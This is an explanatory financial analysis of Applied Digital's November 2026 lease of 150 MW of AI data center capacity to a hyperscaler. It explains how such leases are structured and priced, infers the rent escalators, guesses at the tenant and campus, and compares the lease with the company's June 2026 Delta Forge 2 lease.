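# Applied Digital's November 2026 lease of 150 MW to a hyperscaler: terms and economics

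## How a lease for AI data center capacity works

A data center is a building that houses computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Companies that train and run AI models need many of them. The biggest customers are hyperscalers, which are companies that run computing at very large scale, usually major cloud providers. They build some data centers for themselves and rent others from developers on leases of fifteen years or longer. The tenant pays for electrical power, measured in megawatts (MW), and hardly at all for floor space, because power limits how many chips it can run. The developer Applied Digital announced a 150 MW lease of this kind on 23 November 2026.

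Applied Digital is a Dallas company that designs, builds, owns and operates data centers. It started in 2021 as a cryptocurrency business and, according to Intrinsic Alpha's *Applied Digital Corporation*, was called Applied Blockchain until November 2022. It still hosts Bitcoin-mining machines for a single customer at two North Dakota sites totaling 286 MW. Its five AI campuses are Polaris Forge 1, 2 and 3 in North Dakota, Delta Forge 1 in Boyce, Louisiana, and Delta Forge 2 in another southern state. The campuses are still mostly under construction. In its results of 27 July 2026, Applied Digital (2026) reported about 1,410 MW leased to AI tenants, of which 175 MW was in service.

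### What each side supplies

The developer starts with power. Applied Digital's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, describes securing power and a grid connection ahead of demand as the main constraint on new capacity, so the company looks for large sites where it can get both. It then constructs the building and installs electrical equipment, cooling systems and backup generators, which it says takes 14 to 18 months for a standard data center of about 150 MW. The company can borrow against the signed lease to fund the work through project finance, which is debt repaid from one project's rent. A common measure of the return is yield on cost, which is annual net operating income divided by the cost of developing the building.

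Under a data center lease, the tenant pays for a powered, cooled building and supplies its own chips and servers. A cloud customer pays to use someone else's chips. This difference matters when comparing headline figures, because both kinds of contract can run to billions of dollars. Applied Digital also has a majority-owned subsidiary in the cloud business, ChronoScale, which rents space in other companies' data centers and sells access to its own computing equipment.

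The lease also divides the risk of obsolescence. If a new generation of chips makes the old one worthless, the tenant bears the loss and still owes the rent. If new chips need a different kind of building, the landlord bears that risk when the lease comes up for renewal.

### Two ways to count megawatts

Leases like these are priced by critical IT load, the electrical power available to the tenant's computers. The site's total grid connection, called the utility power, must be larger because cooling also uses power and some is lost on the way to the servers.

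When it announced the Delta Forge 2 lease on 8 June 2026, Applied Digital (2026) reported 1.4 gigawatts (GW, or thousand megawatts) of critical IT load and about 2.15 GW of utility power across its whole portfolio. That is roughly 1.5 MW of grid connection for each megawatt that a tenant rents. This ratio compares capacities, not electricity consumed, so it does not show what share of the power goes to cooling.

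Mixing critical IT load with utility power distorts price comparisons. At the portfolio's ratio, rent of $1.5 million a year per megawatt of critical IT load equals $1 million a year per megawatt of utility power. Applied Digital states its leases in critical IT load, but in its annual report it puts its active pipeline of future sites at over 3 GW of utility power. At the same ratio, that would be about 2 GW of critical IT load, the capacity tenants could rent.

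### The terms, with an invented lease

In this example with invented numbers, a tenant leases 10 MW of critical IT load for ten years and may extend the lease for five more. Rent is $1.5 million per megawatt in the first year and rises by 2% each year.

The ten years are the base term, the period to which the tenant has committed itself. The further five are a renewal option, a right to extend without any obligation to do so. The 2% is the escalator. Contracted revenue is the sum of the rent over the base term, with no discount for the years it takes to arrive. Dividing total rent by megawatts and by years gives rent per megawatt-year, the measure that allows leases of different sizes and lengths to stand side by side. The arithmetic runs as follows:

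- First-year rent: 10 MW × $1.5 million = $15 million.
- Contracted revenue: $15 million × (1.02¹⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.02 = $164.2 million.
- Rent per megawatt-year: $164.2 million ÷ (10 MW × 10 years) = $1.64 million.
- Total if the tenant renews on the same escalator: $15 million × (1.02¹⁵ − 1) ÷ 0.02 = $259.4 million.

A press release could truthfully put either $164 million or $259 million in its headline, but only the smaller sum is a commitment. Unlike either total, present value accounts for when the rent is paid, by discounting future payments to a chosen date at a stated rate. At 8%, with rent due at the end of each year, the base term has a present value of about $109 million when it begins. Average rent per megawatt-year also leaves out timing. The invented lease averages $1.64 million but starts at $1.5 million, while a lease with no escalator could have the same average by charging $1.64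 million every year. A landlord with debts to service would prefer the flat lease because more of the rent arrives early.

A take-or-pay clause makes the tenant pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it. If the tenant in the example fills only 6 MW, it still owes rent on 10 MW. Applied Digital describes all the leases in its portfolio at 31 May 2026 as take-or-pay and non-cancellable, so a tenant that chose to leave would owe the full remaining value of the contract. In the example, a tenant that left after year four would owe the rent for years five to ten, about $102 million. The clause does not protect a landlord that fails to deliver the building.

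The value of a lease this long depends on the tenant's ability to keep paying, so developers advertise their tenants' credit ratings. An investment-grade rating is BBB- or Baa3 or better, depending on the agency, and indicates a low risk of default. Applied Digital said in June that about 70% of its contracted revenue came from investment-grade hyperscalers in the US. The rest comes from CoreWeave, a cloud company that Applied Digital lists separately in its annual report but sometimes also calls a hyperscaler. Applied Digital has sought extra security for the CoreWeave leases, including guarantees from the parent company and a $50 million letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the tenant does not. The letter of credit relates to the first building at Polaris Forge 1 and would cover a little over three months of that building's current rent.

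### What the real portfolio shows about renewals and escalators

Applied Digital put its contracted revenue at about $36.2 billion as of 31 May 2026, all of it from base terms of roughly 15 years. The total rises to about $86 billion if every tenant uses every renewal option. Most of the leases have three five-year options, and Polaris Forge 2 has two. More than half of the larger figure therefore depends on decisions that tenants will not make until the 2040s. The company warned in its June announcement that a customer that does not renew will bring in no further revenue under its lease.

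The escalators are harder to find. Applied Digital (2025) wrote in July of that year that a third lease with CoreWeave would have "the same rent and escalators" as the first two, so at least the CoreWeave leases have built-in increases. The annual report lists the minimum rent due in each coming year across the portfolio, which gives a rough idea of their size. The total rises 0.8%, from $2,281 million in the fiscal year ending May 2030 to $2,300 million the following year. The company expects every building to be in service before then, so new capacity should not be inflating the figure. The 0.8% is a blend of all the leases and excludes variable rent increases, but it is still well below the 2% in the invented example.

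Annual growth of 0.8% is also hard to reconcile with the $86 billion total including renewals. The option years would bring in about $50 billion, 38% more than the base terms, though they cover no more years. Fifteen years of growth at 0.8% would raise the average rent by only about 13%. Either rent steps up at renewal, or the $86 billion total assumes increases that the schedule of minimum rents leaves out.

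### Rent, recoveries and fit-out

Applied Digital's AI business has three sources of income. Base rent is the charge for the capacity and the only one counted in headline totals. Tenant recoveries are payments for running costs that the landlord pays first and then bills to the tenant. Fit-out revenue comes from buying and installing equipment for the tenant as it moves in, which the landlord does at cost plus an agreed markup.

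Applied Digital disclosed all three amounts for the quarter that ended on 31 May 2026. Its finance chief, Saidul Momand, gave the split for the previous quarter, according to MarketBeat.

| Income, $ million | Previous quarter (reported) | Quarter to 31 May 2026 (disclosed) | Related cost in the May quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rent | 44.1 | 44.1 | 4.2 (calculated) |
| Tenant recoveries | 8.1 | 6.5 | 6.4 (disclosed) |
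| Fit-out services | 18.9 | 152.4 | 145.6 (disclosed) |
| Total | 71.0 | 203.0 | |

The previous quarter's $8.1 million consists of power costs passed through to the tenant and other ancillary revenue. The $4.2 million set against base rent is that rent minus the $39.9 million of net operating income the company reported. It excludes depreciation and interest.

Revenue almost tripled from one quarter to the next, while base rent stayed flat. The entire increase came from fit-out work, which ends when the tenant has moved in. The landlord kept $6.8 million of the $152.4 million in fit-out revenue, a markup of just under 5% on its costs. Multiplying the quarter's total revenue of $203.0 million by four would overstate the buildings' annual income by a factor of more than four, because recurring rent was running at about $176 million a year.

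That $176 million came from one building, the 100 MW data center at Polaris Forge 1 that CoreWeave rents, so it equals $1.76 million per megawatt per year. Under an accounting rule, the company adds up the minimum rent over the whole lease and books an equal share in each period, so the figure may differ from the cash it collected. In the invented lease, the landlord would report $16.4 million of rent in the first year but collect $15 million. Late in the lease, it would collect more than it reports.

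### Who pays for the electricity

The tenant pays for most of the electricity. In the notes to its accounts, Applied Digital says that under its leases it generally recovers the majority of its rental expenses, including power, from customers. The quarterly figures are consistent with this. The company recovered $6.5 million against $6.4 million of reimbursable costs, which left it with almost no gain or loss. A rise in electricity prices should therefore mainly increase the tenant's bill.

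The headline value of the leases, $36.2 billion of contracted revenue, also appears to exclude payments for electricity. The annual report's schedule of minimum rents, which excludes reimbursed operating expenses, totals $35.8 billion. Rounding and rent already collected could explain most or all of the difference. If the headline value included fifteen years of electricity for 1,410 MW of computers, the difference would be much larger.

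The landlord still pays some costs. In the year to 31 May 2026 it had $8.5 million of property operating expenses that it could not bill to the tenant, plus $0.7 million of insurance and $0.2 million of property tax. Subtracting these from $99.8 million of base rent leaves $90.4 million, or 91% of the rent, as net operating income, which is measured before interest, income tax and depreciation. The 91% is a weak basis for a forecast because it comes from less than a full year at one building with one tenant, and none of the hyperscaler leases had yet produced any rent. The words "generally" and "majority" also allow a particular lease to divide the costs differently.

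Applied Digital's older Bitcoin business charges its customer a fixed rate for powered space and covers the energy costs out of that rate. The business took in $154.4 million in the same year on 286 MW of capacity, or about $0.54 million per megawatt with electricity included. The AI building at Polaris Forge 1 earns more than three times as much per megawatt, and its tenant pays for most of the power separately.

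## What the November lease says and what it leaves out

Applied Digital announced the lease on 23 November 2026. The news reports *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease for 150 MW* (Faisal, 2026) and *AI-fastighetsbolag skriver hyresavtal värt över 50 miljarder* (Stenlund, 2026, in Swedish) relayed the company's figures the next day. In the table, "disclosed" marks a term that came from the company and "calculated" marks a difference between two announced figures.

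| Term | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 150 MW of critical IT load | Disclosed |
| Base term | 18 years | Disclosed |
| Contracted revenue | About $5.4 billion | Disclosed |
| Longest possible term | 33 years | Disclosed |
| Total rent over 33 years | About $12.7 billion | Disclosed |
| Renewal years | 15 (33 − 18) | Calculated |
| Rent in the renewal years | About $7.3 billion (12.7 − 5.4) | Calculated |
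| Start of delivery | First half of 2028 | Disclosed, as an expectation |
| Tenant | A "tier-one investment-grade hyperscaler" | Disclosed |

If the 18-year base term starts in 2028, it ends in 2046, and the last possible renewal ends in 2061. The start date depends on construction, power supply and permits.

According to Stenlund, Applied Digital also described the commercial terms as better than in its earlier contracts, including higher pricing. The announced totals support the price claim, averaging $2.0 million per megawatt-year, more than any of its earlier hyperscaler leases. The base term is also three years longer than the usual fifteen. Any other improvements are not public, but they could concern payment guarantees, running costs or the tenant's rights to leave, all of which affect the lease's value to the landlord.

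The November lease is Applied Digital's longest but not its largest, despite the headline of Scott (2026), *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Signs Its Biggest Lease Ever*. Earlier in 2026 the company signed two 300 MW leases, at Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3, each worth about $7.5 billion over the base term.

### The effect on the portfolio totals

The company updated its portfolio totals along with the announcement. Most of them follow from adding the new lease to the old figures.

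| Measure | Before | November lease | Calculated total | Company's new figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted revenue | $36.2 billion | $5.4 billion | $41.6 billion | Over $41 billion |
| Revenue with all renewals | About $86 billion | $12.7 billion | $98.7 billion | Close to $100 billion |
| Critical IT load | 1,410 MW | 150 MW | 1,560 MW | More than 1.6 GW |
| Investment-grade share of contracted revenue | About 70% | 100% | 74% | About 75% |
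| Utility power | About 2.15 GW | Not disclosed | | 2.2 GW |

The critical IT load figure of "more than 1.6 GW" is slightly too high. The sum is 1.56 GW, which rounds to 1.6 GW but does not exceed it. Someone probably rounded the sum and then added "more than". It is less likely that Applied Digital had leased at least 40 MW more elsewhere since the summer. At the portfolio's average rent, 40 MW would bring in about $1.0 billion over its base term ($36.2 billion ÷ 1,410 MW × 40 MW). That would raise contracted revenue to about $42.6 billion, and the company would be unlikely to advertise that total as "over $41 billion".

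The investment-grade share is also rounded up somewhat. Before November, the four leases with investment-grade hyperscalers came to $25.2 billion (5.0 + 7.5 + 7.5 + 5.2), or 70% of contracted revenue. The new lease brings them to $30.6 billion out of $41.6 billion, or 74%. CoreWeave accounts for the remaining $11.0 billion, the same amount as before. Its share has fallen from 30% to 26% only because the total has grown, so a CoreWeave default would cost Applied Digital as much rent as it would have in the summer.

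### Who the tenant could be

"Tier-one" has no fixed definition, and investment grade covers ten ratings on S&P's scale, so the description suggests only a large company with sound credit. Neither Faisal nor Stenlund gives the tenant's country, although Applied Digital had described its earlier investment-grade tenants as US-based.

The portfolio figures rule out CoreWeave as the tenant. If it had signed the new lease, the investment-grade share would have fallen to about 61% ($25.2 billion ÷ $41.6 billion) instead of rising.

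In July Applied Digital counted two other customers for its AI campuses, both unnamed hyperscalers. One rents 200 MW at Polaris Forge 2. The other signed three leases in a row, for a combined 810 MW at Delta Forge 1, Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2. The November tenant could be either of these or a newcomer, and the answer changes how far the company depends on a single customer:

- If the customer with three leases signed again, it now accounts for $25.6 billion of the $41.6 billion, or 62%.
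- If the Polaris Forge 2 tenant signed, its share is $10.4 billion, or 25%.
- If the tenant is new, it starts with 13%, and the largest customer's share falls from 56% to 49%.

Prior (2026), in *Applied Digital's (NASDAQ: APLD) $41 Billion Lease Portfolio*, wrote that the June lease at Delta Forge 2 went to "a separate investment-grade hyperscaler". Taken literally, this means the June tenant is not the customer with three leases. But Prior gave no basis for the statement, and the company had named neither tenant, so "separate" may mean only that the June lease was a different deal.

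Applied Digital has usually made clear whether a customer was new. In April Applied Digital (2026) included "New U.S. Based High Investment-Grade Hyperscaler Tenant" in the title of its Delta Forge 1 announcement, and in July it wrote that "the same" hyperscaler had taken the next two leases. The news reports of the November announcement don't indicate whether the customer is new.

### Where the capacity would be

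Applied Digital named the campus when it announced its other 2026 leases, but Faisal and Stenlund don't name one for the November lease. Scott places the 150 MW at the "400 MW Polaris Forge 1 campus" in Ellendale, North Dakota, without giving a source. The same article calls CoreWeave the sole tenant there. Both statements could be true if the campus had space for a second tenant, but the company's figures show that the campus's 400 MW was full.

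Of the 1,410 MW under lease in July, CoreWeave had 400 MW, all at Polaris Forge 1. The two unnamed hyperscalers had the other 1,010 MW (200 + 300 + 300 + 210) at other campuses. The hyperscaler in the November lease cannot have just taken over one of CoreWeave's buildings, because that would have left the portfolio at 1,410 MW and added much less than $5.4 billion to contracted revenue. If Scott is right that the new lease is at Polaris Forge 1, Applied Digital must be enlarging the site to at least 550 MW.

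Company statements about a 150 MW building at Polaris Forge 1 make that campus look like a more plausible site for the lease than it is. In April the company was arranging a $300 million bridge loan, a short-term loan that later borrowing replaces, for a building there. The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Stock Jumps 10% on $7.5B AI Hyperscaler Lease* called it the "150 MW Building 3". In July Applied Digital wrote that a $300 million bridge loan had supported "the fourth building (150 MW)" on the same campus. If these were two different buildings, one might be free for the new tenant.

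The two accounts more likely describe one building under different numbers. Both give the same loan size, loan type and building capacity. The first building has 100 MW, and the second appears to have 150 MW, since the campus had 175 MW running after the second building's first phase and, by Prior's account, 250 MW by November. One more 150 MW building completes CoreWeave's 400 MW. That building already had a tenant in July, when Applied Digital reported that it had agreed with CoreWeave on a plan to assign "the Building 4 lease" to a CoreWeave subsidiary once the subsidiary had an investment-grade rating.

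The change of number remains unexplained. If the July numbering is right, CoreWeave has Buildings 1, 2 and 4, and Building 3 is unaccounted for. Building 3 could be a planned building that Applied Digital had not yet leased, in which case Scott's location would make sense. The gap could equally be the result of renumbering.

The total for utility power offers a weak clue to the lease's location. At the portfolio's usual ratio of about 1.5 to 1, another 150 MW of critical IT load needs a grid connection of roughly 230 MW. That would have raised the total from 2.15 GW in June to about 2.38 GW, but the company reported 2.2 GW. Even allowing for rounding, the total rose by at most about 0.1 GW, which is less than the IT load alone. The lease may be at an existing campus whose spare grid capacity was already in the June total, though the figures don't show which one. Or the company may not yet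 have secured all the power for this lease and left the missing part out, which would fit with its warning that delivery depends on power supply.

Polaris Forge 2 is a candidate site on that reading. According to Fierce Network's *Applied Digital pens $5B AI factory lease with unnamed hyperscaler*, the tenant of its first 200 MW holds a right of first refusal on another 800 MW, so Applied Digital must offer the tenant that capacity before leasing it to anyone else. If the November capacity is there and the right still stands, the existing tenant either leased it or declined it. Delta Forge 1 looks too small without an expansion, because Applied Digital described it in April as a 430 MW campus and the existing lease takes 300 MW, leaving at most 130 MW.

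The lease could also be for a new campus. In July the company was marketing another 1.7 GW across several states, and when it announced the November lease, it did not link the lease to any of the sites whose financing it discussed. Faisal refers to "the campuses behind the new lease" after listing the funding dates for Delta Forge 1, Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2, but those dates are for leases the company had signed earlier.

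### The rent schedule and the renewal options

The rent schedule is undisclosed, but the two announced totals imply that rent must rise substantially at some point in the 33 years. Rent averages $300 million a year over the base term ($5.4 billion ÷ 18) and $487 million a year over the renewal years ($7.3 billion ÷ 15), which is 62% more.

A steady escalator of 3% would produce exactly this pattern:

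- Ratio of the announced totals: $12.7 billion ÷ $5.4 billion = 2.35.
- Ratio at 3% a year: (1.03³³ − 1) ÷ (1.03¹⁸ − 1) = 1.652 ÷ 0.702 = 2.35.
- First-year rent at 3%: $5.4 billion × 0.03 ÷ 0.702 = $231 million.

Because the company rounded both totals, any constant rate between roughly 2.8% and 3.2% would fit. On this schedule the rent would reach about $380 million in year 18 and keep rising through the renewals.

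The same totals would fit a flat $300 million a year for 18 years, followed by a jump to $487 million when the tenant renews. They would also fit an escalator below 3% with a smaller jump. The company's older leases are a reason not to assume a 3% escalator, because their renewal years are worth far more than their slow-growing minimum rent would suggest, and whatever causes that gap could also be present in the new lease.

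The difference for Applied Digital is largest in the first year, when it has just finished paying for the building. Rent that year would be $231 million with the 3% escalator and $300 million without one, a gap of $69 million.

The number of renewal options is also unclear. The 15 years could be split into three five-year options, as in most of the existing leases, or covered by a single option. Five-year options would let the tenant leave every five years. It is also unclear whether the contract fixes the rent for the renewal years, which would make the $7.3 billion a price the tenant can accept or refuse, or resets the rent to the market rate in 2046, which would make the figure a forecast.

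### Terms that are not public

The earlier leases show what is normal for Applied Digital, but they are an imperfect guide to the November lease because the company says it obtained better terms.

| Term | November lease | Earlier leases |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's name | Not disclosed | Disclosed only for CoreWeave |
| Existing or new customer | Not disclosed | Three leases with one unnamed hyperscaler |
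| Campus | Unconfirmed | Disclosed |
| Rent schedule and escalator | Not disclosed | Combined schedule of minimum rents only |
| Renewal options | 15 years in total; number and pricing not disclosed | Mostly three of five years; pricing not disclosed |
| Take-or-pay | Unconfirmed | Yes, for all leases at 31 May 2026 |
| Termination rights | Not disclosed | Some tenants may leave after long construction delays |
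| Payment security | Not disclosed | Guarantees and a letter of credit from CoreWeave |
| Running costs | Not disclosed | Tenants generally reimburse the majority |

A take-or-pay clause matters most here, because without one the $5.4 billion might depend on how much capacity the tenant uses. The lease probably has one, since Applied Digital used the term for all three hyperscaler leases it reported in July, and a large tenant that accepted it three times in 2026 would have set a precedent for the next lease. But neither news report of the November announcement mentions such a clause, and "contracted revenue" is the company's own label for the total.

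Termination rights are harder to guess. Prior quotes a warning in the annual report that tenants may, in some circumstances, be able to end their leases if construction runs far behind. The warning does not specify which leases or how long a delay would have to be. A tenant that agreed to a higher rent and a longer term may have asked for stronger protection against late delivery in return, but nothing public shows whether it did.

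The next quarterly report, for the quarter that ended on 30 November, may settle part of this. The latest one, filed on 7 October before the new lease, listed $35.7 billion of minimum lease payments. If the next report includes the lease in full, that total should rise by about $5.4 billion, less the rent collected in the meantime. A much smaller rise would suggest that part of the headline sum is variable rent or otherwise falls outside the guaranteed minimum.

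The yearly breakdown could also help distinguish a flat rent from one with a fixed 3% escalator. Before the November lease, the minimum rent due in the fiscal year ending May 2031 was about $2.3 billion. If the new building is fully in service by mid-2028, the flat rent would add $300 million to that year and the escalating rent about $245 million. An escalator tied to inflation might not appear, because the breakdown leaves out variable increases.

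## Comparing the price with the June 2026 lease at Delta Forge 2

Applied Digital's June 2026 lease at its Delta Forge 2 campus is the closest comparison for the November lease. The two were announced less than six months apart, both tenants are investment-grade hyperscalers, and rent from both should start in the first half of 2028. The June terms come from Applied Digital's announcement.

| Term | June lease | November lease | Basis |
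|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (critical IT load) | 210 MW | 150 MW | Disclosed |
| Base term | 15 years | 18 years | Disclosed |
| Contracted revenue | About $5.2 billion | About $5.4 billion | Disclosed |
| Longest possible term | 30 years | 33 years | Disclosed |
| Total rent with every renewal | About $12.7 billion | About $12.7 billion | Disclosed |
| Renewal years | 15 | 15 | Calculated |
| Rent in the renewal years | About $7.5 billion | About $7.3 billion | Calculated |
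| Take-or-pay | Yes | Unconfirmed | Disclosed for June only |
| First capacity | First quarter of 2028 | First half of 2028 | Disclosed, as expectations |

Both leases come to about $12.7 billion with renewals, which looks like a copying error but isn't one. The company's portfolio totals reflect each lease separately. In May, when Applied Digital (2026) announced its Polaris Forge 3 lease, the portfolio was worth $73 billion with all renewals. It reached $86 billion after the June lease and close to $100 billion after the November one. The match is a coincidence of size and price:

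- June: 210 MW × 30 years × $2.02 million = $12.7 billion.
- November: 150 MW × 33 years × $2.57 million = $12.7 billion.

### Probably the same tenant

The two leases probably have the same tenant. On the July earnings call, Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, said the company was in advanced negotiations with two existing investment-grade customers about expansions. One was for about 100 MW at Polaris Forge 2, and the other was for about 150 MW in a third building at one of the two Delta Forge campuses. The June tenant rents capacity at both Delta Forge campuses. Cummins expected the new leases to keep substantially the same terms, but with "materially higher lease rates than the existing leases and possibly longer duration".

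The simplest explanation is that the November lease is the Delta Forge expansion. It fits on capacity, price and length, and Cummins had described a 150 MW lease as almost ready four months earlier. This is still an inference, because news reports of the November announcement don't name the tenant, Scott places the lease at a different campus, and a new customer could also have wanted 150 MW.

Delta Forge 1 seems the likelier of the two campuses. The existing lease there covers two buildings of 150 MW each, according to Data Center Frontier's *300 MW Hyperscaler Lease Validates Applied Digital’s AI Infrastructure Financing Model*, so the new lease would add a third building of the same size. The campus would then have to grow beyond its announced 430 MW.

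The lease now looks less likely to be at Polaris Forge 1, where Scott placed it. According to a regulatory filing by Applied Digital, CoreWeave's first two leases there, signed in May 2025, cover Building 2 (100 MW) and Building 3 (150 MW). Together with Building 4, they account for the campus's full 400 MW, so Building 3 is not available for another tenant.

If the two leases have the same tenant, their prices are easier to compare because the credit risk would be the same. If the other terms are also much the same, the landlord and tenant split the running costs in the same way, and most of the difference in rent would be a change in price.

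It also shows how much the terms improved. Cummins valued the two expansions together at over $6 billion on existing rates and lease lengths. The 150 MW share of that can be estimated from the June lease:

- 150 MW on the June terms: $5.2 billion × 150 ÷ 210 = $3.71 billion.
- With three more years at the same average rent: $3.71 billion × 18 ÷ 15 = $4.46 billion.
- As signed in November: $5.4 billion.

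The landlord got about $1.7 billion more than the June terms would have given it for this capacity. About $0.74 billion of that comes from the longer commitment and $0.94 billion from the higher rent.

### The gap in average rent

Rent per megawatt-year follows directly from the disclosed totals:

- November: $5,400 million ÷ (150 MW × 18 years) = $2.00 million.
- June: $5,200 million ÷ (210 MW × 15 years) = $1.65 million.
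- Gap: 2.00 ÷ 1.65 = 1.21, so the November average is 21% higher.

If the company rounded each total to the nearest $0.1 billion, the true gap is between 19% and 23%. Using the same measure, Scott reports that the November rent is about 20% above the rent in the company's earlier hyperscaler deals. Scott adds that the investment bank Roth Capital thought the price supported its long-held view of where Applied Digital's rents were heading, although Roth cut its share price target at the same time.

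The June lease still brings in more rent each year, averaging $347 million over its base term, compared with $300 million for the November lease. The November lease has the larger headline value only because it runs three years longer.

Those three years also complicate the comparison of averages. If the rent rises every year, they are the most expensive years of the 18-year lease and raise its average. Some of the 21% would then come from the length of the lease.

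### Working out the escalators

Neither lease has a published escalator, but the ratio between its two announced totals implies one, provided the rent rises at a constant rate for the whole period, renewals included. Call the first year's rent R and the escalator g. The rent over the first n years then adds up to R × ((1 + g)^n − 1) ÷ g. The same formula with N in place of n gives the total over the full term of N years. Dividing the full total by the base total removes R:

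Full total ÷ base total = ((1 + g)^N − 1) ÷ ((1 + g)^n − 1)

For the November lease, n is 18, N is 33 and the ratio is 2.35, which gives the 3.0% calculated earlier. The June lease is easier to solve because its full term is exactly twice its base term, and the right-hand side shrinks to 1 + (1 + g)^15:

- Ratio of the June totals: $12.7 billion ÷ $5.2 billion = 2.44.
- Growth over 15 years: (1 + g)^15 = 2.44 − 1 = 1.44.
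- Escalator: 1.44^(1/15) − 1 = 2.5%.

Because the totals are rounded, the rate of rent growth for the June lease could be anywhere from 2.3% to 2.6%. A more exact calculation than the earlier one puts the November rate between 2.9% and 3.1%. The ranges do not overlap, so on this model the November rent rises faster as well as starting higher.

The first year's rent follows from the escalator:

- November: $231 million, as calculated earlier, or $1.54 million per megawatt.
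- June: $5,200 million × 0.025 ÷ (1.025¹⁵ − 1) = $290 million, or $1.38 million per megawatt.

The November lease's starting price would be only about 11% above the June lease's. The announced totals are rounded, so the difference could be anywhere from 6% to 16%.

Comparing the first 15 years of each lease removes the difference in length. If rent rises 3% a year, the November lease brings in $230.6 million × (1.03¹⁵ − 1) ÷ 0.03 = $4.29 billion over those years, or $1.91 million per megawatt-year, which is 15% more than the June lease. The remaining $1.11 billion comes in years 16 to 18, at an average of $2.47 million per megawatt-year, which raises the overall average to $2.00 million.

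| Rent per megawatt-year | November | June | Gap | Basis | Useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $1.54 million | $1.38 million | 11% | Inferred | Checking whether rent covers interest when the building opens |
| First 15 years | $1.91 million | $1.65 million | 15% | November inferred, June calculated | Comparing prices over equal commitments |
| Base term | $2.00 million | $1.65 million | 21% | Calculated | A quick comparison from the announced totals |
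| Full term with renewals | $2.57 million | $2.02 million | 27% | Calculated | Little, since the tenant may never pay it |

### Whether the rent really rises that way

No company document confirms an escalator of 2.5% or 3%. Rallies' *Applied Digital Q1 FY2026 Revenue Soars 84% with CoreWeave Data Center Expansion* gives the only stated figure, annual escalators averaging 3% on the company's 15-year leases, but cites no source for it. The summary also predates both leases and describes a portfolio that then depended heavily on CoreWeave. At most, it makes 3% plausible for the industry.

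The Polaris Forge 3 lease, which the June tenant signed in May, was probably priced on the same pattern as the June lease. Fierce Network's *Applied Digital inks $7.5B lease for fourth AI factory campus* puts it at $7.5 billion over 15 years and up to $18.2 billion with all options. If the full term is 30 years, the implied escalator is 2.4%, close to the June figure. The similar escalators don't show that rent rises at a constant rate, because the calculation assumes this for both leases. When a lease's full term is twice its base term, the method measures only how much more rent the second half brings in than the first. For the June lease the difference is 44%, which could come from a steady 2.5% escalator or from 15 years of flat rent followed by a 44% increase.

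The company's schedule of minimum rents favors something closer to the jump. Across all the leases signed before November, the minimum rent rises by only $19 million between the fiscal years ending in May 2030 and May 2031. Steady escalators would use that up quickly:

- Polaris Forge 3, with first-year rent of about $421 million rising at 2.4%, would add about $10 million a year.
- Delta Forge 2, with first-year rent of $290 million rising at 2.5%, would add over $7 million.
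- Delta Forge 1, with the same tenant, capacity and base-term value as Polaris Forge 3, would add another $10 million if its rent follows the same pattern.

These three leases would add about $28 million, not counting any increase from CoreWeave's leases, which the company says have escalators. So base-term rents in at least some of the hyperscaler leases must rise more slowly than the announced totals imply.

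Variable rent, such as increases tied to inflation, probably doesn't explain the difference. The schedule excludes it but still adds up to $35.8 billion, close to the headline value of $36.2 billion for the same leases. The headline base-term totals therefore can't include much variable rent. If the June lease has an inflation clause, the landlord should collect more than $5.2 billion over the base term, and the company has left the extra out of its headline value.

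The June schedule is therefore most likely close to flat for 15 years, at about $347 million a year. The November lease was not yet in the schedule, so its pattern is less certain. It could also be nearly flat, particularly if the tenant is the same and the parties changed little besides the price and length. Or the improved terms the company mentioned could include a real 3% escalator.

The comparison of first-year rents changes completely with these assumptions:

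| First-year rent per megawatt | June rises 2.5% a year | June is flat |
|---|---|---|
| **November rises 3% a year** | $1.54 million against $1.38 million: 11% higher | $1.54 million against $1.65 million: 7% lower |
| **November is flat** | $2.00 million against $1.38 million: 45% higher | $2.00 million against $1.65 million: 21% higher |

In the top right cell, the awkward case for the company, the lease with the higher advertised price brings in less rent per megawatt at the start, when the landlord's debt is largest.

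The 15-year comparison depends much less on the assumed rent schedule. The June lease's average over its first 15 years is $1.65 million under any schedule, because its base term is exactly 15 years. The November average ranges from $1.91 million with a 3% escalator to $2.00 million with flat rent. The price increase is therefore between 15% and 21%, and the schedule of minimum rents suggests it is in the upper half of that range. The increase would be below 15% only if the November rent rose by more than 3% a year during the base term.

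In July, Cummins told analysts that rental rates had risen over the previous six months and that the talks behind the three most recent leases had been going on for "a significant amount of time". The June lease's price may therefore have been set earlier in 2026 or before. If so, the gap between the two leases reflects more than five months of market movement, which would help explain its size.

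### Present value

A rent comparison ignores the fact that the November tenant has committed itself for longer. Present value takes in the level of the rent, its timing and the length of the commitment. With payments at the end of each year and a discount rate r, the base-term rent is worth the following when the lease starts:

First-year rent ÷ (r − g) × (1 − ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + r))^n)

The table uses two interest rates from Applied Digital's own debt, 7% on notes sold in June 2026 (Applied Digital, 2026) and 9.25% on notes from November 2025. The escalators are the inferred 3% and 2.5%.

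| Present value of base-term rent | November | June | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per megawatt, at 7% | $19.1 million | $14.6 million | 31% |
| Per megawatt, at 9.25% | $16.1 million | $12.6 million | 28% |
| Whole lease, at 7% | $2.86 billion | $3.06 billion | −7% |
| Whole lease, at 9.25% | $2.41 billion | $2.65 billion | −9% |

Per megawatt, the November lease is worth 28% to 31% more than the June lease. Its total value is lower, even though its contracted revenue is $0.2 billion higher, because it covers 60 MW less and much of its rent arrives in years 16 to 18. Discounted at 7% a year, a dollar received then is worth about a third of a dollar received at the start.

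Doubts about the escalators matter less here than they did for the first year's rent. If both rents are flat, the November lease is worth $20.1 million per megawatt at 7% and the June lease $15.0 million, a gap of 34%. If one rent is flat and the other rises, the gap is 27% or 38%, depending on which one rises. The November lease is worth clearly more per megawatt in all four combinations of flat and rising rents.

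At a 7% discount rate, about half of the gap between the two leases comes from the November lease's extra years. On the inferred escalators, the first 15 years of November rent are worth $16.7 million per megawatt, $2.1 million more than the June lease, and years 16 to 18 add $2.3 million. The landlord will still own the Delta Forge 2 building in those later years and can lease it again, so the November lease's advantage is certainty about who pays and how much. That advantage is worth the full $2.3 million only if the building would otherwise stand empty.

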